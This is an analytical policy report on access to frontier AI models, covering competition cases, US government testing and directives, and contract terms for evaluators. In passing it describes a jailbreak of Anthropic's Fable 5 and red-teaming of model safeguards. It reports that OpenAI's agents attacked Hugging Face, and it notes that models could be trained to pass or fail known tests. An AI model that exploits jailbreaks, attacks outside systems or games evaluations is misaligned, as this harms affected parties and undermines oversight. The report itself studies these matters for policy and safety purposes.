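
Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. It accepted that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI's policy, but found that this influence had not become control. It had earlier closed its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic on similar jurisdictional grounds. These decisions did not settle whether the partnerships were good for competition. In July 2025, after a separate inquiry into cloud computing, a panel at the authority recommended that it consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft.

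American courts have dealt with AI exclusivity mostly in the Google search monopoly case. In March 2025, the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. In September, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. The ruling concerns which apps phone makers may install and does not require Google to give anyone early access to a Gemini model or its weights.

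In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on very large platforms. In December it opened a case against Meta for shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order temporary access. The Meta case is relevant here because it tests whether a large company may withdraw access from AI competitors that depend on it, although these competitors wanted access to WhatsApp's users rather than to Meta's models.

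### Windsurf and Cursor

Model developers have twice withdrawn their models from well-known coding tools because of who was acquiring the company behind the tool. Both companies used the models through hosted access, so the developers could simply turn it off.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off nearly all the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, whose coding assistant could run on Claude. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that he had received less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

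Van Klinken (2025) noted in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* that nobody had confirmed the purchase at that point. It then fell through. In July Google hired Mohan, another start-up called Cognition bought what remained of Windsurf, and Anthropic, Windsurf's main supplier, restored the access it had cut off weeks earlier over the reported sale.

Cursor, a larger coding tool, got much more notice. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares. Shah and Kalia (2026) report that it completed the purchase in August. Cursor's contract with OpenAI let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would end the contract, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. That gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most the contract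 provided for.

OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX had also told Fortune (2026) and other outlets that it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months. OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor of distillation, but a supplier could reasonably worry about selling model outputs to a customer whose owner is building a competing model.

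OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because it sells its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turns access to models into a competitive weapon. The withdrawal is partial, because developers who use Cursor can still connect it to supported OpenAI models with their own accounts. Cursor's more serious loss is probably access to future OpenAI models, starting with Astra, which OpenAI began to release six days after the announcement.

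A licensee with a readable copy of the weights would have been in a stronger position than either company. Microsoft would be physically able to keep running OpenAI's models if their partnership broke down, and its licence allows it to use them through 2032. This security gives large partners a reason to negotiate for weights even when hosted access would meet their technical needs.

### What competition law requires

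In the United States, a company may generally choose its customers. The Supreme Court stated this in *Colgate* (1919) and allowed an exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three ski mountains stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth. In *Trinko* (2004) the court described that case as close to the outer limit of the law. The federal appeals court for California and other western states set out the exception in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). A monopolist may have to keep dealing with a competitor only if three conditions hold:

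1. It ended a voluntary and profitable relationship.
2. Its only conceivable purpose was to give up profit now in order to earn more later by excluding competition.
3. It already sells the same product to similar customers.

Cursor could argue that it meets the first and third conditions, because it had bought OpenAI's models for nearly four years and OpenAI still sells them to others. The second condition would be very hard to prove, because OpenAI has said it worries about broken contracts. A claim would probably fail before a court reached these conditions, since OpenAI would first have to be a monopolist, and Anthropic and Google sell comparable models. Windsurf would have faced the same problems with a claim against Anthropic, which could have pointed to the shortage of computing power as its alternative explanation.

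European law is somewhat more open to such claims, but it too applies only to dominant companies, and regulators seldom find a company dominant if its market share is below about 40%. Under *Bronner* (1998), refusing access is unlawful only if the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company that asks, access is indispensable to that company, and there is no objective justification. In February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice dropped the indispensability requirement for platforms that a dominant company built for others to use, though security can still justify a refusal. A public API looks much more like such a platform than weights that the developer keeps for itself. A dominant developer might therefore have to justify cutting off an API customer, but almost nobody could force it to share its weights.

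American courts apply a different test to exclusive contracts. They ask whether the contract closes off a substantial share of the market to competitors, and rarely object if the share is below 30 or 40%. They then weigh the harm against benefits such as new investment. A few weeks of early access for one chipmaker would almost certainly pass. A long exclusive licence from the leading developer to the largest cloud company would be less likely to pass. Courts are stricter when competitors agree to refuse to deal with someone, so partners in an early-access programme should be careful about voting on whether their rivals may join.

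### Freedom to choose or a duty to deal

The strongest reason to let developers choose who gets access is that they pay for the models. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and fewer investors would finance one if competitors could demand access on the first day. A competitor that gets access can also distil the model, training its own to imitate it. A court that ordered access would have to set the price, the speed of service and the safeguards, then revise them with every new model. If a model is dangerous, each additional recipient also increases the risk of a leak.

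But the maker of a coding tool like Cursor has few suppliers to choose from. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sell their own coding tools, so every major supplier of closed models competes with its customer. A customer refused by one supplier can switch to another, but if they all refuse, each for its own plausible reason, independent toolmakers could disappear without any company having a monopoly or breaking the law. Safety is also a convenient excuse for refusing, because outsiders can seldom check whether the customer was really a risk.

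The disagreement depends mostly on whether good substitutes remain available. Developers now often overtake one another, and open models follow some months behind, so a general duty to supply competitors is hard to justify. That would change if one developer got far ahead and stayed there, especially if its model became necessary for defending computer systems. Even then, the argument would be for requiring hosted access, which can be limited or withdrawn, because a forced transfer of weights could not be undone if the court later reversed its decision.

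A narrower duty would burden developers much less. They could give existing customers reasonable notice and wait until a takeover is certain before acting on it. Cursor's users had 76 days' notice, which let them prepare, but Windsurf's had only five days, which left them almost no time. Once a model is on general sale, a developer could also offer it to competing businesses at the same time and on the same terms, unless it has specific evidence of misuse. Neither American nor European law requires this of a developer that isn't dominant, so for now customers have to negotiate it into their contracts.

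## Governments that receive models early and help choose who else does

Competition law seldom forces a developer to share a model, but governments can get early access in other ways. American and British officials test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. In June 2026 the US government also began to influence which companies could use new models, first through an executive order and then, ten days later, by restricting two models that Anthropic had already released. Nearly all of this concerned hosted access. The main exception was a 2025 export rule on weights, which the US government abandoned before companies had to comply.

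### What government testers receive

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main point of contact for testing commercial AI. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

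NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how testers evaluate models before public release and may continue afterward. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers learn little about the harm a model could do if it refuses to answer. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

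NIST does not mention weights, and query-only access (AL1) would be enough for most of this work. CAISI therefore gets access earlier than the public and with fewer restrictions, but that access may still be query-only. It is less clear what level of access classified testing involves. A developer could install the weights on a government machine, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos, or it could run the model in a cloud approved for secret data and keep control of the weights. The government has a reason to want its own copy for such tests, because the developer can read queries under ordinary hosted access, and a question about a nuclear weapon design might itself be secret.

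The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent. In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5, the institute, the US government, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total testing the model's safeguards by attacking them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Testers can do this work by querying the model, without holding its weights. When Google DeepMind widened its partnership with the institute in December 2025, it promised to share proprietary models, which could include weights but more likely means access to use the models. Neither government body is publicly known to hold a closed developer's weights under its testing agreements.

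### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with AI developers. It has three steps:

1. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities.
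2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to select those partners.

The tests in the first step cover only hacking. A model that was unusually helpful for making biological weapons but ordinary at finding software flaws could fall outside the order. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how close its model came to the threshold.

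The 30 days in the second step end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public gets it. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March, its partners on 31 March and everyone else on 30 April, the government has it 60 days before the public. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May would have allowed the government 90 days with a model before the partners got it, while some industry officials wanted 14. Many leading models lose first place in less than 90 days, so under the draft a model could have lost its lead before any partner received it.

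The order's only criteria for choosing partners are promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure. A separate section directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Glasswing's first group left out these kinds of organisation, so government involvement could widen early access as well as restrict it.

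The order does not mention weights. It makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure, but doesn't specify them. The limits on use matter because the NSA spies on foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones, and a month with a model that finds software flaws would help it do both. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws, with the NSA among the agencies responsible. But it does not explicitly require an agency to report flaws it finds while testing a model.

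Two clauses limit the order's legal force. Under one, the section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Under the other, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company left off the list of partners could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both hosted models for all customers.

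The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which it described as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product and had received only verbal evidence, so officials may have known something it did not.

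Anthropic's broader argument depends on the difference between a narrow jailbreak, which gets a model to help in particular circumstances, and a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak. Instead, it tries to make universal ones difficult to find and to detect successful attacks quickly. It keeps customers' data for 30 days to help with this. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

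That seems a good objection to treating any jailbreak as grounds for a recall. Officials could reasonably reply that one narrow jailbreak makes others more likely, and that Fable 5 had more dangerous abilities behind its safeguards than older models did. A sensible threshold would depend on what the jailbroken model lets an attacker do that existing models don't. Applying that threshold would require the evidence that Anthropic says it never received in writing.

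The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, found that some early Glasswing members had kept access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Roughly 200 organisations had that model, including the US government. The Next Web attributes the continued access to the scope of the export directive rather than to the members' merit, which fits Anthropic's statement that the directive did not affect its other models. This was slightly odd, because the model that Anthropic had withheld from the public remained available while the one with safeguards for general use became unavailable. However, a few hundred known organisations are much easier to monitor than hundreds of millions of users.

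The government began to relax the restrictions two weeks later. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the less permissive model. That makes sense if the government was worried about whether Fable 5's safeguards could prevent misuse by unknown users, since the users of Mythos 5 were a small, approved group.

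On the same day, OpenAI announced that the administration would initially decide who got its most powerful model, PYMNTS reports. The company opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners known to the government before releasing it in July. This was also hosted access. The government was already involved in choosing partners before the 1 August deadline for agencies to design the voluntary process.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. On 12 June, Anthropic had already described monitoring for successful attacks, so it's hard to tell how much this promise added.

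Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. That goes further than the order, under which developers and officials choose partners together, though the two may be hard to tell apart in practice. A developer that has just watched a competitor lose its two best models for more than two weeks has good reason to accept the government's suggestions, even if nobody threatens it.

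### The August framework

On 4 August the White House showed invited companies the finished framework for the voluntary process. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on unnamed people briefed on those meetings.

| Subject | What the sources describe | What was still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | How the framework defines either condition |
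| Government review | Up to 30 days, with officials from several agencies | Which official settles a disagreement |
| Security during the review | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whose machines and whose employees |
| Trusted partners | Early access to covered models | Who qualifies, and whether foreign governments can |

The framework's security rules affect weights most directly, because storing a model means storing its weights. The description does not make clear whether the high-security environments belong to the government or the developer. If they belong to the government, officials would receive far more than NIST describes in its testing agreements. If they belong to the developer, the weights stay where they are and the framework mainly restricts the developer's own staff.

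Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. Tests on an almost finished model are more likely to apply to the version customers get, but they leave less time to correct a serious problem. By then, the developer's staff may also have used the model for months. A model that a company never intends to release would presumably not go through this review.

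The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. That is realistic, since nobody can recall published weights. But this is also why a warning would be most useful before release, so it is less clear why the framework leaves out testing open models at that stage. The exclusion may have less to do with security than with the administration's wish for American companies to publish open models.

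The exclusion was meant to spare smaller and open-source developers, but Fortune reports that some feared customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that open-source developers were also largely absent from the preview of the rules.

Even the invited companies had trouble knowing what they had agreed to discuss. They saw a draft and sent back changes, but they could not scan or photograph the final document at the August meeting and were essentially relying on memory afterwards, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The final copy had no process for publicly reporting real incidents that models cause before their release, although the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July had just shown why such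 a process might be useful.

Keeping the tests classified is easier to defend than keeping the procedure secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most. Publishing the definition of a trusted partner, or the rules on who may see a model during review, carries neither risk. Secrecy about the procedure can also discourage companies from joining a voluntary scheme. Semafor reports industry concern that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer their models because they know too little about the process. Administration officials were meanwhile planning a public event to promote the scheme.

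The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership of the trusted partner programme might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", though companies were confused about it.

Since then the administration has put more emphasis on companies policing themselves. On 29 September six companies signed the one-page, voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check them, and outside audits, among other measures. Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

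Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form their internal teams by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These milestones don't cover who gets a model early or who may hold its weights, but they could affect privileged access indirectly, because an auditor who checks internal controls may find out which employees and partners can access an unreleased model.

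### Export controls on weights and on use

The US government had earlier tried to control the export of weights directly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published a rule on the spread of advanced AI. One provision would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The rule largely exempted companies based in the United States or 18 close allies, and did not cover published weights.

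A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with a trillion weights that uses all of them for every token would therefore pass the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count in the estimate.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. It objected that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries outside the favoured group. The 2026 directive therefore needed a different basis.

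| | Weights rule of January 2025 | Directive of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricted | Sending weights abroad | All access by foreign nationals, including queries |
| Which models | Closed models above a computing threshold | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Treatment of allies | Broad exemptions for 18 countries | No exemption in Anthropic's account |
| Form | A published rule | A letter to one company |
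| Outcome | Withdrawn before most duties applied | Lifted after 18 days |

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic's statement refers only to "national security authorities", so the exact legal provision is uncertain.

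American export law offers a likely legal basis for the directive. The Commerce Department can write to an individual company and require a licence for a particular item, even if no general rule requires one. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's country, which would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California.

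These powers less clearly cover queries to a model, because the Commerce Department has generally not treated using software over the internet as exporting it when the user downloads nothing. The argument for control is stronger for an employee who can read the weights or training code than for a customer who can only chat with the model. Anthropic complied at once and the government lifted the controls within three weeks, so no ruling settled how far the powers extend.

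### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer may also want to limit how the government itself uses a model. The Pentagon used Claude on classified networks, as far as is known, through cloud services rather than by holding a readable copy of the weights. In early 2026, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

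The two sides failed to agree, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. In late June, Axios' *Scoop: Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) still described "a bitter four-month standoff" between the company and the administration.

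The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for some uses, and that the law has not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. Both arguments have some force. A private company is a poor substitute for a legislature, but requiring uses to be lawful is a weak limit if officials interpret the law in secret.

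How far a developer can make its conditions stick depends on what the government has received.

| What the government has | How the developer can enforce a limit on use | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the developer's own service | Filters, logs and closing the account | Use of answers already received |
| A model in a classified cloud | Refusal training, plus any filters and reviews the contract allows | Uses that its cleared staff never see |
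| A readable copy of the weights | The contract, and refusing to supply the next model | Retraining and continued use of the copy |

OpenAI tried to stay near the top of this table with its own cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon. This arrangement is firmer than a promise because the government would need OpenAI's help to change how the model behaves, but it doesn't determine who would win a serious disagreement. Anthropic also kept its weights, and the government could still use its purchasing power, a supply chain designation and, as became clear in June, export controls. There is no public proof that the contract dispute led to the directive against Fable 5.

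A readable copy of the weights would shift the balance of power much further towards the government. The developer's remaining leverage would be that the copy becomes outdated, which matters less in a war or an emergency than in ordinary office work.

### Who should choose the partners

The administration argues that it should help choose who gets early access because it has information that developers lack. The NSA knows which foreign groups are attacking American networks, and officials may know that a small water company is more exposed than a famous bank. A developer also has a commercial reason to favour its largest customers. On this view, the government supplies information and the developer keeps the final decision, which is roughly what the order provides for.

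Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the White House was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The order explicitly rejects licensing, but his description fits the events of June and July fairly well, because two developers needed the government's agreement before they could offer their best models as they wished. Whether it fits the later framework depends largely on what happens to a developer that declines to take part, and no company is publicly known to have declined.

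The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, how officials evaluate models or who the trusted partners are. A company could then lose access to an important tool without knowing why, and outsiders could not tell a security decision from a favour to a political ally. The government's long dispute with Anthropic gives this worry some basis, even if officials had good reasons for every step. Stan reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

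Some names on a partner list might help an attacker by showing which organisations have a powerful model to steal or use without permission. Publishing the criteria and the number of partners instead of those names would avoid most of that risk. Anthropic named its Glasswing launch partners, so the case for concealing every name seems weak.

Developers accept some government power over releases. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the June directive met none of these standards. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, also called for a formal process, according to PYMNTS. Large developers can afford to take part in such a process, which is a reason to discount their support a little. Small developers might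 find even a fair process expensive.

Allied governments have the least say. They were left guessing how the framework would work because the White House decided to keep it private, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Some already depended on American models for their defence. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had reportedly received access through Glasswing, and British officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. But the June directive, as Anthropic described it, treated a British government tester like any other foreign national.

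An ally that fears another sudden shutdown could ask for weights on its own soil. A readable copy would keep working if Washington cut off hosted access, but sending the weights abroad might require an American licence, and each copy would give thieves another target. The ally could instead rely on open models, which are several months behind the frontier, or negotiate notice periods and exemptions for allied defenders while it still has access. Negotiating is the cheapest option and keeps the weights in fewer places, but a developer's promise of notice is worth little if its own government can order an immediate shutdown.

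## What a trust-based access agreement needs to contain

Recipients have to accept terms, whether a developer or a government picks them. Under hosted access, the developer can enforce those terms by closing a recipient's account. Once a recipient has a readable copy of the weights, the developer mostly has to trust it to follow the terms.

Hurel and colleagues at RUSI give a detailed list of possible terms, matching seven risks with technical controls, procedures and contract clauses, and naming who is responsible for each. The list is meant for outside evaluators of closed models, but most of it would also suit banks, laboratories and licensees. RUSI makes the developer responsible for every technical control, which works when the model runs on the developer's machines. This needs to change when the weights are on the recipient's machines, because the recipient then has to operate many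 of those controls itself.

### Intentions, security and people

A developer that calls a recipient "trusted" may mean that it trusts the recipient's intentions, its security, or its staff and suppliers. Mistral's early customer may have had good intentions and secure systems, but one of its employees still posted the weights. A company with excellent security could also be planning to copy the model.

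| What the developer trusts | Evidence for it | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's intentions | Its owners, funders and competing products; its conduct under earlier agreements; a purpose that plausibly needs the model | A false purpose, or a later change of plan |
| Its security | An outside test of the machines and accounts that will reach the model | Weaknesses that appear later, or that only a better attacker would find |
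| Its staff and suppliers | A list of named people and subcontractors, background checks, records of use | A first offence, or a supplier's own suppliers |

Evidence about intentions is the weakest, because a dishonest applicant can prepare most of it. Security is easier to check, since a tester can try to break in. A developer that is unsure about a recipient's intentions should therefore limit what the recipient could do with the model rather than ask for more assurances.

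### Terms to settle before access

Eligibility rules address the risk that a developer admits an organisation because it is famous or pays well. They should require applicants to disclose their owners and report any change of ownership, because a competitor can buy a trustworthy company. Once someone has copied the weights, these rules don't restrict whoever gets the copy next.

The agreement should also name a purpose narrow enough for somebody to check, to guard against gradual drift into other work. "Security research" could cover almost anything, but a reviewer can compare a bank's queries with "finding flaws in payment software that the bank maintains". Toh and Jain add a sensible rule for grading access to AI systems: a harmless purpose cannot lower the controls that a system's capability requires. A purpose clause is hard to enforce against someone with a readable copy of the weights.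 *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's published models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

The recipient should then get the shallowest access that serves the purpose. Otherwise a developer may hand over weights only because that is easier than building a narrower service. The developer can start with queries (AL1) and go deeper only if the recipient can name a task that queries cannot do. A company that wants a model adapted to its own documents can often train it through the developer's service (AL2), and one that wants privacy may need only a separate hosted instance. This is probably the most valuable term in the agreement because it can avoid creating a copy of the weights, though it does not help with copies that already exist.

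RUSI recommends a mandatory assessment of an evaluator's security before access begins, which addresses the risk of theft through a poorly secured recipient. The assessor should test the machines that will have access to the model, because a certificate for a company's head office is poor evidence that its laboratory is secure. The recipient should repeat the test after any major change to its systems. Fixing a weakness after a thief has taken the weights protects only later models.

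Finally, the agreement should give access to named people, each with their own account and hardware security key. The recipient should need the developer's consent to add a subcontractor. In the Mythos Preview case, one contractor's permissions helped a group get in, and a list of approved organisations would not have stopped them. Named accounts control who can use a service, but anyone with a readable weights file and enough hardware can run the model without an account.

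### Terms that apply during use

Logs help a developer find unreported misuse, but only if someone reviews them. They can also expose sensitive information about the recipient. A bank's queries may reveal flaws in its software, and an evaluator's queries reveal its test questions, which the developer could use to train the model to pass the test. The agreement should therefore limit which of the developer's staff can read the logs and forbid training on them. When a recipient runs a readable copy of the model on its own machines, the only logs are those the recipient chooses to keep.

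Limits on distillation protect the developer from a recipient that would use the outputs of the developer's model to train a competing one. A developer that hosts its model can look for suspicious patterns of queries, but a recipient with the weights can produce training data in private. RUSI suggests a strict ban on "distillation-style" data logging during the evaluation period. This seems too broad, because evaluators have to keep transcripts to support their findings. It also seems too narrow, because a recipient could train on saved answers once the evaluation ends. It would be better to allow storage for a stated purpose and forbid training other models on the outputs without permission, even after access ends. If the developer permits distillation, as Google reportedly does for Apple, the agreement should also cover the distilled model's safeguards and who may have its weights.

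A ban on onward sharing should cover modified versions and student models as well as the original weights, and any approved subcontractor should sign the same terms. Mistral's contract with its early customer presumably had such a ban, but the customer's employee leaked the model anyway. Such a clause lets the developer sue after a leak, but does not help it retrieve the file.

RUSI rates the ability to change weights as high-risk for manipulation in its risk matrix, but its list of controls has no entry for that risk. The closest control is sandboxed fine-tuning, which it lists under jailbreaks. An agreement should also require the recipient to record every change, keep altered versions separate from the original, and get approval before anyone else uses them.

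The agreement should require recipients to report suspected and confirmed incidents within a set number of hours, so that the developer can respond sooner. Anthropic took two weeks to notice the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview. RUSI would also require evaluators to report dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours, and it recommends legal protection for research done in good faith. Similar protection should cover prompt reports of security mistakes, because a recipient that expects severe penalties for an honest report has a strong reason not to make one. The developer cannot recall leaked weights, but notice gives it time to warn people the model could harm.

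### Expiry, revocation and proof of deletion

Hosted access should end automatically on a set date. RUSI recommends automatic expiry and a search for dormant accounts, since an attacker can take over an account that nobody is watching. Renewal should require a current reason for access. A readable copy of the weights, by contrast, will keep running after the contract ends unless the recipient stops it.

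The agreement should treat revoking access in an emergency differently from revoking it for business reasons. A developer with evidence of theft needs to suspend access within minutes. If it only wants to stop serving a competitor, it should give the recipient reasonable notice, which Cursor received and Windsurf did not. Kembery and colleagues recommend that companies publish their criteria for withdrawing access, and that governments consider how to help those who lose it. If the recipient has readable weights, the developer can only send a letter telling it to stop using them, and sue if it refuses.

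Deletion is the hardest term to verify. Linwei Ding's signed statement to Google shows that a signature is weak evidence of it. A developer can get better evidence by requiring the recipient to register every copy from the first day, including backups, and by having staff watch the recipient destroy each registered drive when access ends. This would catch a forgotten backup, but not a copy that a dishonest recipient had kept off the register.

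The developer is in a much better position if it sent the weights encrypted and can withhold the key, but withholding the key does not help if somebody has already extracted the weights.

### Why evaluators may need deeper access than customers

A customer mainly needs a model to do their own tasks well, but an evaluator has to find out what it might do in situations nobody has tried. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for deeper access. It argues that queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because there are far too many possible inputs to test.

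An evaluator with access to the model's internals can also calculate gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. It can train the model briefly to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back, and it can study what information the model represents.

Suppose an evaluator is testing whether a model adapts its answers to users' politics. With queries alone, the evaluator can pose as a range of conservative and liberal users and compare the answers. If they don't differ, another wording might still reveal a difference. With access to the model's internals, the evaluator can train a simple classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's internal signals. If the classifier fails, the model may not represent the user's politics, in which case it cannot adapt to them. Casper and colleagues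 consider this stronger evidence than a set of examples. It still isn't proof, since a better classifier might have succeeded.

Charnock and colleagues add that better access can make evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability or overestimate one. Seeing the probability of each token gives a more precise estimate from fewer runs. They suggest query-only access for minor updates, partial access to internals for big jumps in capability, and full access when a decision to release the model depends on the results. They think developers could clearly provide partial access now.

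*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query-only access should be the minimum for an audit. Queries are easy to repeat and show how the system behaves in practice. The paper adds that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. The case for deeper access is compatible with this minimum, because some audits may need more. However, developers have an interest in granting only the minimum. Casper and colleagues note that Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

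Evaluators rarely need a copy of the weights for any of this. None of the testing methods that Casper and colleagues compare requires one. Without one, evaluators have to trust that the developer's service is running the right model, and the developer can support that trust with attestation and a hash of the weights.

### What the September 2026 promises specify

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. As Constantin reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings. Ten days later OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess models during training, which is earlier than usual and leaves more time to correct problems. It was talking to METR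 and Redwood Research, which had both investigated the attack on Hugging Face. But it named no partner and set no access terms, and said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture and will pay it at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so the two companies depend on each other commercially. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet.

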